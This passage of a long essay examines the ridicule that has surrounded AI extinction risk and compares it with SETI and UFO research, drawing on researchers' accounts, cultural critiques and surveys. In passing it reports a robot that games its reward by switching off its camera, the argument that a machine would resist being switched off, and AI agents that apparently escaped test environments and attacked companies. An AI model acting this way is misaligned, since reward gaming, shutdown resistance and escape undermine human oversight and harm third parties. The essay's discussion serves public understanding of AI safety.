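His own career went well. He became a professor at Cambridge and then at Montreal. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he also spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute before leaving in early 2024. He might have risen faster with a different subject, but arguing with his supervisor about extinction in front of the whole laboratory as a student evidently didn't stop him from becoming a professor.

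The fear he describes may still have been real. He was well placed to hear of it, because researchers who shared his concern would have been more likely to confide in him than in a sceptic. But he was also asking the committee for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and his case is stronger if experts kept quiet out of fear. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger had given an explanation that doesn't require fear. He wrote that by 2012, after several waves of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving a car. They dismissed outsiders who raised the alarm as ignorant, although many researchers didn't know the arguments either.

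### Russell, Ng and the planet Mars

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was harder to call ignorant because he had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Air Mail reported in August 2026 that he had been describing the technology as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, and that "no one much listened". Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers discounted him for another reason, classing him with "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before their own. This was a lazy way to dismiss an argument, but it came from a rising school's disdain for an older one rather than from any association with film robots.

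Russell described the reception himself in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), where he accused his colleagues of "denial". He had read or heard the argument, for example, that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had compared the fear of killer robots to the fear of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms.

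Russell was most surprised by a report on the future of AI from AI100, a long-term study by AI specialists. It stated that "unlike in the movies" there was no race of superhuman robots on the horizon, and that such robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument for this in the report, and suspected that researchers were uniting to defend AI against what they saw as attacks. The mention of films also looks like boundary work, though the specialists were writing for readers who had seen the films and might have thought the comparison would help them.

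Other critics gave reasons. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one into them. Russell replied that a machine doesn't need one to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving almost any objective. This is an ordinary scientific disagreement, but Russell classed LeCun's argument as denial, along with the remark about calculators. Russell doesn't report losing a grant, a student or a post. When he wrote the article, he was directing a research centre at Berkeley that he had founded to work on the problem.

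The most famous joke about AI risk came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He seems to have first made it in an early 2015 interview that appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought machines taking people's jobs was a bigger worry.

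In that version, Ng was explaining how he chose to spend his own time. He soon shortened it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that in March 2016 he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng repeated the comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The short version makes fun of the people who worry. A student who heard it would have learned what a leading employer in the field thought of the topic, without hearing his reason.

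Russell replied that when to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was wrong. In his view, AI researchers were already spending heavily to reach their goal without planning for what came next, like people preparing to move to Mars without asking what they would breathe there. Russell's asteroid example assumed that readers would take such a threat seriously, although in 2003 Michalowski was still complaining about the giggle factor over asteroids.

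### How safety became a technical subject

In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Many of its examples involved a cleaning robot. If engineers rewarded the robot whenever it saw no mess, it could earn the reward by switching off its camera instead of cleaning the room.

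This robot doesn't have to be clever or malicious. Researchers can build a simple version, measure how often it cheats and test a remedy, and a reviewer can judge the results without having an opinion about AI catastrophe. Yet the underlying worry is the same as Russell's, that a machine will pursue the objective people gave it instead of the one they meant. The paper mentioned superintelligent machines only briefly, arguing that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

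Krueger thinks this paper and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference both gave the subject some legitimacy. He had seen a milder form of the paper's approach in the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, which accompanied its open letter. That document explained in dry language that a system pursuing a task would naturally avoid being switched off. In his email to Bengio's group, Krueger complained that the document didn't convey enough urgency, and guessed that it had been toned down on purpose to gain wider support.

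He was probably right that some people deliberately toned things down, but silence about extinction is weak evidence of fear. Many researchers who study cheating robots just want to stop the cheating. Others may have left extinction out for the good reason that they had nothing rigorous to say about it.

SETI scientists tried something similar with less success. NASA gave their search a blander name but left the work the same, while AI safety researchers changed both the name and the work. Like astrobiologists who study microbes on Earth, they produced results that were useful even if the larger question stayed open. This also made it easier to get paid than in SETI, because companies that sell robots want them to work safely, but no company needs to know whether anyone is transmitting from another star.

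The drawback of this approach was that technical safety papers left out why some of their authors thought the work was urgent. By 2016 the people Krueger met at conferences accepted safety as a research topic, but they still weren't interested in whether AI would kill everyone.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has written about being a skeptic. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner in San Francisco that OpenAI held for researchers to discuss the implications of GPT-2, a text generator it had just built. He went because he saw no serious risk in GPT-2 and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now writes that he was right about GPT-2 but "for the wrong reasons", since it was harmless only because it was incompetent. He explains his skepticism as disagreement with the worriers and doesn't mention any fear for his reputation.

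### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Bengio explains his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument but went on "looking the other way". He believed human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and that society would enjoy plenty of benefits first. He was glad some people studied safety, but didn't think he needed to.

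When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio blames his need to think well of his own work. He doesn't say that he was afraid of looking foolish. He told Time that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realize that something he had worked for might be catastrophic. Three years later, he was harder on himself in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to employees of the leading AI companies. He wrote that he had minimized his colleagues' arguments and fallen into "motivated reasoning",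 believing what allowed him to keep doing the work he loved.

If Krueger's memory is accurate, Bengio once attributed such fears to science fiction. Bengio's own account gives a different reason for his resistance, so he may have brought up science fiction partly because it was a convenient way to end an uncomfortable discussion. But people are poor judges of their own past motives, and Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that open-minded scientists should neither ridicule other people's views as science fiction nor express certainty that doom is coming.

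Second-hand accounts of such confessions may be inaccurate. In May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. The newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated this as something he had told the BBC, but Bengio says he never said it to anyone.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose online course had drawn Krueger into the field, spoke out shortly before Bengio. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. Bengio credits him with one of the arguments that made the danger look closer. Digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another almost at once, whereas people exchange about 39 bits of information a second by talking.

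Both men changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. Years of work to make the subject respectable may have prepared them, since Bengio had at least read Russell's book, but it hadn't been enough to persuade them. SETI scientists have never had comparable evidence, such as a signal that kept getting stronger, to show sceptical astronomers.

Soon afterwards, Krueger initiated a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, who are among the most cited scientists in the field.

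### Speaking openly in 2026

The subject's standing has gone up and down since then. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced a podcast in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* by observing that people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had moved on from talk of extinction. They returned to it within months, after AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke out of their test environments and attacked real companies. These incidents make Ng's joke look dated. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but only 11 years later researchers could study agents that had acted against instructions.

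In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two colleagues who still worked there publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

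Academics were just as open. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from 23 September, begins with the agents that had escaped their containment. Bengio said the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Council speeches very similar to his. The following month, Nichols (2026) reported on another open letter, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Three years earlier, people in the White House press room had laughed when a reporter quoted a prediction of extinction.

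The giggle factor has largely gone for researchers like these, who are either famous or work for companies whose leaders discuss the same danger. A junior lecturer in a department that regards the subject as hype may still face it, but hardly any such lecturers have published accounts.

### Employers and rival camps

The researchers who left their jobs in 2026 had a different reason from the one Krueger gave the Canadian committee. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risk but were racing ahead anyway. He didn't complain of ridicule. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also blames competition, which he says pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

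The people in these disputes mostly agree that the danger is real but disagree about what to do. Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic when Nolan reported their remarks, so an employee could evidently say in public that AI might kill everyone and keep the job, at least for the time being. Leaving over that belief can cost an employee more, because it means giving up a well-paid job at a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported value of up to $2 trillion. Benton, however, already had a job to go to at METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe AI systems are.

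Professors with secure posts can criticize AI companies more freely than company staff can, but they also face criticism. Krueger says that in the mid-2010s some researchers began to see talk of superintelligence as a distraction. He thinks this started the rift between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned more with present harms such as discrimination. Some critics now call the fear of extinction a corporate scam that makes the companies' products look powerful.

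Krueger answers that people were working on AI safety before today's leading companies existed. He is right that the companies didn't invent the worry, since the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But the companies could still exploit it, and a professor who warns of extinction may now be suspected of helping them advertise. That would again be stigma by association, this time with technology companies rather than doomsday prophets.

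Some of the scorn comes from within AI safety. Mattila reports that since leaving the British institute, Krueger has called many of the methods for managing the risk "silly" and "BS". He now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. Bengio is gentler in his open letter. He says he doesn't judge people who stay at the leading companies and that there are real reasons to stay, but he urges those who put safety first to leave. Safety researchers at Anthropic can therefore expect to have colleagues who find their work alarmist and colleagues who find it complicit.

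### Missing testimony

Some people have done well out of AI safety. Dario Amodei, a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", now runs Anthropic, though his career has also involved building powerful AI. In October 2026 Bengio reported that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. That is dozens of times what NASA spent on technosignature research between 1994 and 2024. But Bengio was already among the world's most cited scientists when he took up the subject, so his funding doesn't show that it helps an ordinary academic's career.

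Academics rarely say that working on AI safety got them hired or promoted, and sceptics rarely say that their scepticism has harmed their careers. The lack of such accounts may not mean much. Scientists who choose a subject just before it becomes fashionable tend to credit their own judgement, and few would write an essay about how much the choice had helped their careers. A sceptic who lost a grant in 2025 might not know why, just as a researcher worried about AI might not have known in 2014.

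As with SETI, the larger gap is the lack of accounts from people who gave up. Price, Russell and Krueger all persisted, and events have since made their concern look more reasonable. This gives them a good story to tell, and perhaps a sharper memory of the people who laughed.

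## Cultural criticism: the links to science fiction and to end-of-the-world belief

Krueger recalls that Bengio once blamed fears of AI on too much science fiction. Krueger also suspected that strangers at conferences were humouring him as if he belonged to a cult. Scholars of popular culture and religion have examined both associations. Their work helps explain what people have in mind when they laugh at such fears, though it can't measure damage to careers.

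### Bad films and alien life

Adam Frank and many others blame UFOs for the scorn that SETI attracts. Wright and Oman-Reagan see much truth in this but don't think it fully explains the scorn. Physics and astronomy are also associated with fringe beliefs, such as New Age ideas about crystals, energy fields and quantum phenomena, but nobody laughs at quantum mechanics because of them. They suggest that SETI's particular trouble comes from science fiction, most of which is badly made. They mention its cheap production, clumsy acting and poor dialogue, and point out that it dominates most lists of the worst films ever made. People who hear about a search for aliens think of these films first.

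This explanation covers some cases that the association with UFOs doesn't. Michalowski complained of a giggle factor over asteroid impacts, which have little to do with UFOs but were the subject of two Hollywood disaster films in 1998. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke predicted that engineers would build a space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground into space, "about 50 years after everyone stops laughing". Senator Bryan's Martians also owe more to fiction than to UFO reports, since H. G. Wells's 1898 novel described them invading England.

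But the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Most people know physics from school and from things like X-rays and nuclear weapons, so crystal healing is a small part of what they associate with it. SETI has not found aliens and few people have studied it, so UFOs may be most of what the public associates with it. A small field without results may not survive its cranks as physics evidently has.

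Bad science fiction films aren't enough to explain the ridicule either. Black holes, cloning and trips to Mars all appear in bad films, yet scientists who work on them get grants. Alien microbes are the subject of a monster film, *The Blob* (1958), and NASA still funds astrobiology.

The two influences are also hard to separate. Wright and Oman-Reagan list a flying saucer landing on the White House lawn among their film clichés, but film-makers got their saucers from UFO reports. When congressional staff told Veggeberg about saucers and little green men, they could have had either source in mind. To test the influences separately, an experimenter could show film posters to some grant reviewers and UFO reports to others, then ask them all to score the same SETI proposal. Wright and Oman-Reagan offer no such evidence.

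Scientists' behaviour suggests that they see association with UFOs as a greater danger than association with science fiction. SETI researchers distance themselves from UFO claims, but many are openly fond of science fiction. The historian Charbonneau (2024) recounts in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* that Frank Drake named his 1960 search Project Ozma after a princess in the Oz novels. In 2017 an astrobiology conference held a series of panels called "Seeking the Tricorder", after a gadget in *Star Trek*. Fiction also draws people into space science. The astronaut Mae Jemison said that Lieutenant Uhura, a *Star Trek* character, had inspired her.

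In a footnote, Wright and Oman-Reagan mention another possibility, that people may giggle because they are nervous. Intelligent aliens might threaten humanity's privileged place in the universe in a way that slime on another planet doesn't. Nervousness explains better than bad films do why people accept the search for microbes but laugh at SETI. It might also explain some of the laughter in the White House press room, though not the laughter at space elevators, which threaten nobody. The most likely explanation is that films and UFO reports spread the same few images, and people had little else to associate with SETI.

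### Robots on film

SETI scientists complain that films have made their subject look silly, whereas experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that films had drawn too much attention to the danger of AI catastrophe. They complained that the familiar stories about AI came from Hollywood and science fiction rather than from the state of the technology. They thought these stories polarised opinion and distracted people from present problems. One interviewee said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean it was the greatest risk.

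Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for fanciful assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 database records. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness or other inner states, and one stipulated that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality".

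Stuart Russell's argument about switching machines off applies equally to a machine with no feelings, although a machine that fears death does sound like a film character. Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so they probably missed many technical papers whose authors had avoided such language. Their review shows that part of the literature is weak, but the best arguments have to be judged separately.

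### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison with religious belief in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), which examines popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and will then set up a purified kingdom where those people will live forever in glorified bodies.

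Moravec and Kurzweil tell a similar story without God. They treat the human body as the enemy, because it learns slowly, forgets and dies. They predict that evolution will soon produce supremely intelligent machines, and that people will escape death by copying their minds into them. They even expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduce the pattern to four elements: a split between mind and body, alienation from the body, a glorious new world of computation, and human beings remade to live in it.

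The similarities are detailed enough to be hard to dismiss as coincidence. Many people predict disaster, but resurrection is a strange conclusion to draw from faster computers. Kurzweil called the project a "spiritual quest". Geraci also found different ideas about robots in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow made objects to be sacred. Priests there performed rituals when early industrial robots arrived in factories, and workers brought the machines flowers. If engineers with similar technology can imagine such different futures, culture probably explains part of the difference.

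Geraci's four elements fit Kurzweil closely, but they hardly fit Krueger. Moravec and Kurzweil promised salvation, whereas Krueger and Russell warn of a disaster. Ancient apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, a news feature that quotes Geraci. A warning that AI may kill everyone offers no such comfort. Krueger also campaigns to prevent the disaster, so he doesn't think it is preordained.

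Geraci and Robinson extend the discussion to human extinction by using "apocalypse" in its popular sense of any end of the world, including nuclear war. Their symposium grew out of a 2018 conference held in a marquee in Bedford, England, on a site that an apocalyptic sect founded in 1919 had believed was the Garden of Eden. The sect's last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus. The organisers wanted a serious discussion of apocalyptic belief and chose the marquee partly because it would be fun, but the venue would have been awkward for an AI researcher already worried about looking like a doomsday prophet.

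### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political criticism. Torres used to belong to one of the movements they attack. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they consider influential in AI, and explained it at a 2023 event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

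| Movement | Main idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | Expect machines that rapidly improve themselves |
| Cosmism | Spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason better |
| Effective altruism | Use data to decide how to do the most good |
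| Longtermism | Give great weight to people in the far future |

Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Torres says that their racism and contempt for disabled people are still common in that movement and related ones. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, adds on its page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres argues that those who fear extinction and those who want to speed AI up imagine the same utopia of digital minds spreading through space, and that they differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

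Their strongest argument is that engineers can test a system that has a specific application, but nobody can properly test whether an AGI is safe because nobody has defined what it is for. The Center for Genetics and Society reprinted the abstract in which they make this argument. The argument doesn't depend on the history above, and someone who fears extinction could accept all of it.

Gebru also recalled that when Elon Musk was comparing AI to the devil, around a decade before the event, many people in the field were "laughing at" him and others like him. She had no wish to make such people look persecuted, so her memory is good support for Krueger's account of the same years. She had met someone who argued that even a tiny chance of extinction by AI mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this "ridiculous", but she had heard the argument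 before she rejected it, and it is reasonable to doubt that tiny probabilities should decide everything.

She said that by 2023, the people her colleagues had laughed at were at the forefront of AI funding and were preventing her from doing her job. Critics of AI risk could now complain of being pushed aside, as people worried about it had a few years earlier.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that Torres's real objection may be to analytic moral philosophy, in which repugnant thought experiments are common. Torres had cited one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concluded that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than a vast number of people each getting an eyelash in the eye. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the acronym critically, writes in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that both the pessimists and the enthusiasts are sincere. Because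 the acronym covers people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, it is little help in judging which of them are right.

### Grba's critique

The artist and scholar Dejan Grba combines the two lines of criticism in *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a conference paper he posted online in February 2026. He argues that science fiction makes some ideas about AI attractive to engineers, whether or not the ideas are sound. He accuses existential-risk scholars of turning these ideas into philosophy that serves the technology industry.

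Grba's best example is Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never developed much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear holocaust would. People who don't share Bostrom's hopes for the future have no reason to accept that definition. Grba also objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but doesn't explain how it would become superintelligent.

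Grba is less convincing when he says there is no reason to think a program built to pursue a set goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom argues that power would be useful for almost any purpose, so the program needn't value it for its own sake. Grba also does some mocking himself, writing that ideas like AGI cater to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" and calling psychological maturity "chronically iffy" in computer science. Such remarks might reasonably put off a young researcher, but they aren't evidence against the danger.

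### What a resemblance can prove

Geraci said that Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises were important "whether or not they are plausible". The essayist Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, concluding that the predicted AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones and that the warnings therefore matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

A warning can resemble end-of-the-world belief and still describe a real danger, as warnings of nuclear war do. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The review lists other failed prophecies but concludes that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

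The resemblance to religious belief still has some value as evidence. If people believe in an AI apocalypse because it satisfies an old religious longing, the number of believers and the strength of their conviction are weak evidence that the danger is real. It therefore matters whether people came to worry for other reasons. Bengio and Hinton became worried late, after seeing what AI systems could do, and SETI scientists had the same worry decades earlier.

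In 1965 the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky, later Sagan's co-author, warned that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization", such as the creation of artificial intelligent beings. Six years later, scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world. Both came long before most of the movements in Gebru and Torres's acronym, although transhumanism was older and Russia had had Cosmists since the 19th century.

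SETI scientists had a practical reason to discuss such dangers. In 1961 Drake presented an equation to estimate *N*, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that could be transmitting. Its simplest form is *N* = *R* × *L*, where *R* is the number of such civilizations that arise each year and *L* is how many years each one lasts. If one arises every ten years, there will be about 100 at any time if each lasts 1,000 years, and about 100,000 if each lasts a million. Anyone deciding whether a search was worthwhile therefore had to consider what might destroy a civilization. AI complicates the estimate, because machines that replaced their makers could go on transmitting. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute expects that any aliens we find will be AI.

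Charbonneau thinks these scientists were projecting the fears of their own time onto the universe. At the 1971 conference, the astronomer James Elliot proposed that the two superpowers explode their combined nuclear arsenals all at once, far from Earth, to get rid of the weapons and send a signal to aliens. More recently, SETI scientists have proposed looking for industrial pollution. Geraci similarly criticizes Kurzweil for reading his culture's hopes into an unknown future. The two subjects share a background among Cold War scientists who were used to thinking about how civilizations end, though Charbonneau doesn't show that today's AI researchers got their worry from SETI.

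SETI also offers a good example of how to treat an argument whose author has objectionable politics. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that a spacefaring species could have crossed the Galaxy many times by now, which became a standard argument against the existence of aliens. Wright and Oman-Reagan report that Hart described himself as a white separatist, and suspect that his talk of "colonizing" the Galaxy was no accident. SETI scientists nevertheless answered his calculation in many papers. The arguments for AI risk deserve the same treatment, whatever their authors believe about eugenics or space.

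Many people who take extinction seriously don't want the future Bostrom describes. Grba admits that the field is not monolithic, and he draws much of his case against its "techno-utopian" side from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price asked in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) why we shouldn't care about both. Individuals can reasonably do so, but institutions have limited time and money. A legislature that spends a year debating a bill about hypothetical future models may have no time left for biased hiring software. According to Bareis and colleagues, critics made this complaint about a Californian bill in 2024. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of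 imminent AGI tilts many debates about AI's effects on society.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms. It finds the charge largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown. However, attention might have grown more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

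Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

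Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group of the third experiment considered more likely than catastrophe.

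One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance, so the earlier drop may have been too.

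The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately afterwards, but they can't settle the complaint about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same distinction and leaves open the effects on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

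The results also bear on the giggle factor. The catastrophe headlines made readers take the danger somewhat more seriously, perhaps because they sounded like a sober newspaper. If most people found extinction simply laughable, the headlines should have had no effect, or even made readers more dismissive. Getting people to act is harder. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and they blame people's reluctance to think about death and the lack of any connection to their own lives, rather than ridicule.

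Hoes announced the findings on social media, saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious, but points out that any bias she had would have been against the people her results helped.

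## Surveys: what academics say they think and what they fear from colleagues

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments on members of the public, but professors are the ones who vote on tenure. In 2022 three American academics surveyed professors anonymously about what they thought of research on UFOs and whether they would hold such research against a colleague. AI researchers have answered larger surveys, but mostly about how dangerous AI is rather than how they treat each other.

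### Professors and UFOs

Marissa Yingling and Charlton Yingling of the University of Louisville and Bethany Bell of the University of Virginia published the results of their UFO survey in two papers, in 2023 and 2024. According to the University of Virginia's *UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings* (2023), they emailed nearly 40,000 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities. 1,549 replied, and the published results cover 1,460 of them, a little under 4 per cent of those invited.

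Of these, 37 per cent had some interest in doing research on UAP, according to Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things*. Fewer than 1 per cent, or at most 14 people, had ever done any.

This survey is the closest we have to evidence about scientists who stay out of a ridiculed field. The Yinglings and Bell wrote to professors in general, so they could reach those who were curious about UAP and had worked on something else. But most professors have "some degree of interest" in many subjects they will never study, so we can't tell from the survey how many would have taken up UAP if nobody ridiculed it.

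Darrell Evans, who studies UAP, writes in Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs* that fear explains part of the gap. Respondents worried that they would lose funding, that colleagues would ridicule them or that their careers would be quietly derailed, and some had been told to "be careful". Physicists, who are among the best equipped to study lights in the sky, also feared ridicule.

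The low response rate makes all these figures uncertain. People who were interested in UFOs or had a sighting to report had more reason to respond, and 18.9 per cent of respondents said that they or someone close to them had seen something that might count as a UAP. Professors who thought the subject absurd could delete the email, and many recipients apparently took it for spam, according to the University of Virginia. One recipient told the researchers, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck." If the most scornful professors were the least likely to answer, the survey understates hostility.

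The respondents also came from many fields. Courthouse News reported that physicists, psychologists and political scientists each made up about 10 per cent, so any result for physicists rests on roughly 150 people. On every question about recent UAP news, most respondents said they were "not at all aware". Many were giving an opinion on a subject they had hardly thought about, although professors voting on a colleague's tenure might know just as little about it.

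### A committee of ten

In their 2024 paper, the Yinglings and Bell reported that 7.4 per cent of those who answered said they would vote against a colleague's tenure or promotion because the colleague did UAP research. Another 27.95 per cent said they might, and almost two thirds gave neither answer.

Several people judge each candidate, so the chance of facing at least one definite opponent is higher than 7.4 per cent. Suppose a committee has ten members, drawn independently and at random from professors like those in the survey, who vote as they said they would. Each member has a 0.926 chance of not being a definite opponent, so the chance that none of the ten is one is 0.926 to the tenth power, or about 0.46. The chance of at least one definite opponent is therefore about 54 per cent.

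One vote rarely decides a case, though. It would take six no votes to defeat the candidate, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the people who said they might vote no.

| Who votes no | Chance of at least one opponent | Chance of six or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only those who said they would | 54% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| Those, and half of those who might | 91% | 0.9% |
| Those, and everyone who might | 99% | 10% |

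Even in the bottom row, a candidate with otherwise solid support has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a hostile majority. But academics don't always decide by simple majority. Members talk before they vote, and an opponent who speaks with conviction may persuade undecided colleagues. At many American universities, several bodies also consider the case, and outside experts write letters about it. If 30 people have a say, the chance that at least one is a definite opponent rises to 90 per cent.

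The table treats a committee as a random sample of 14 disciplines, which a real committee isn't. Members of one department may share an attitude, which would make both friendly and hostile committees more likely than the table shows. The biggest uncertainty is the views of the 96 per cent of professors who didn't reply. If professors as a whole are twice as hostile as the respondents, the 54 per cent becomes 80 per cent, and if they are half as hostile it becomes 31 per cent.

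It's also unclear what the people who said "might" meant. Some may have meant that they would oppose anyone who studied the subject. Others may have meant that they would oppose a colleague whose UAP research was bad, as a conscientious professor should on any topic. Separating the two would require asking a similar group the same question about an unremarkable topic and comparing the answers.

### Why more people fear punishment than would punish

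The 2024 paper's main finding is that more professors feared punishment for UAP research than said they would punish anyone for it. The fear may be partly mistaken, and professors might be freer to study UAP if they knew what their colleagues thought. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance: most people privately accept something but keep quiet because each believes the others don't.

But the committee example shows that the two figures can differ even if everyone is well informed. A candidate faces many colleagues, so the few who would punish them can give almost every candidate good reason to worry.

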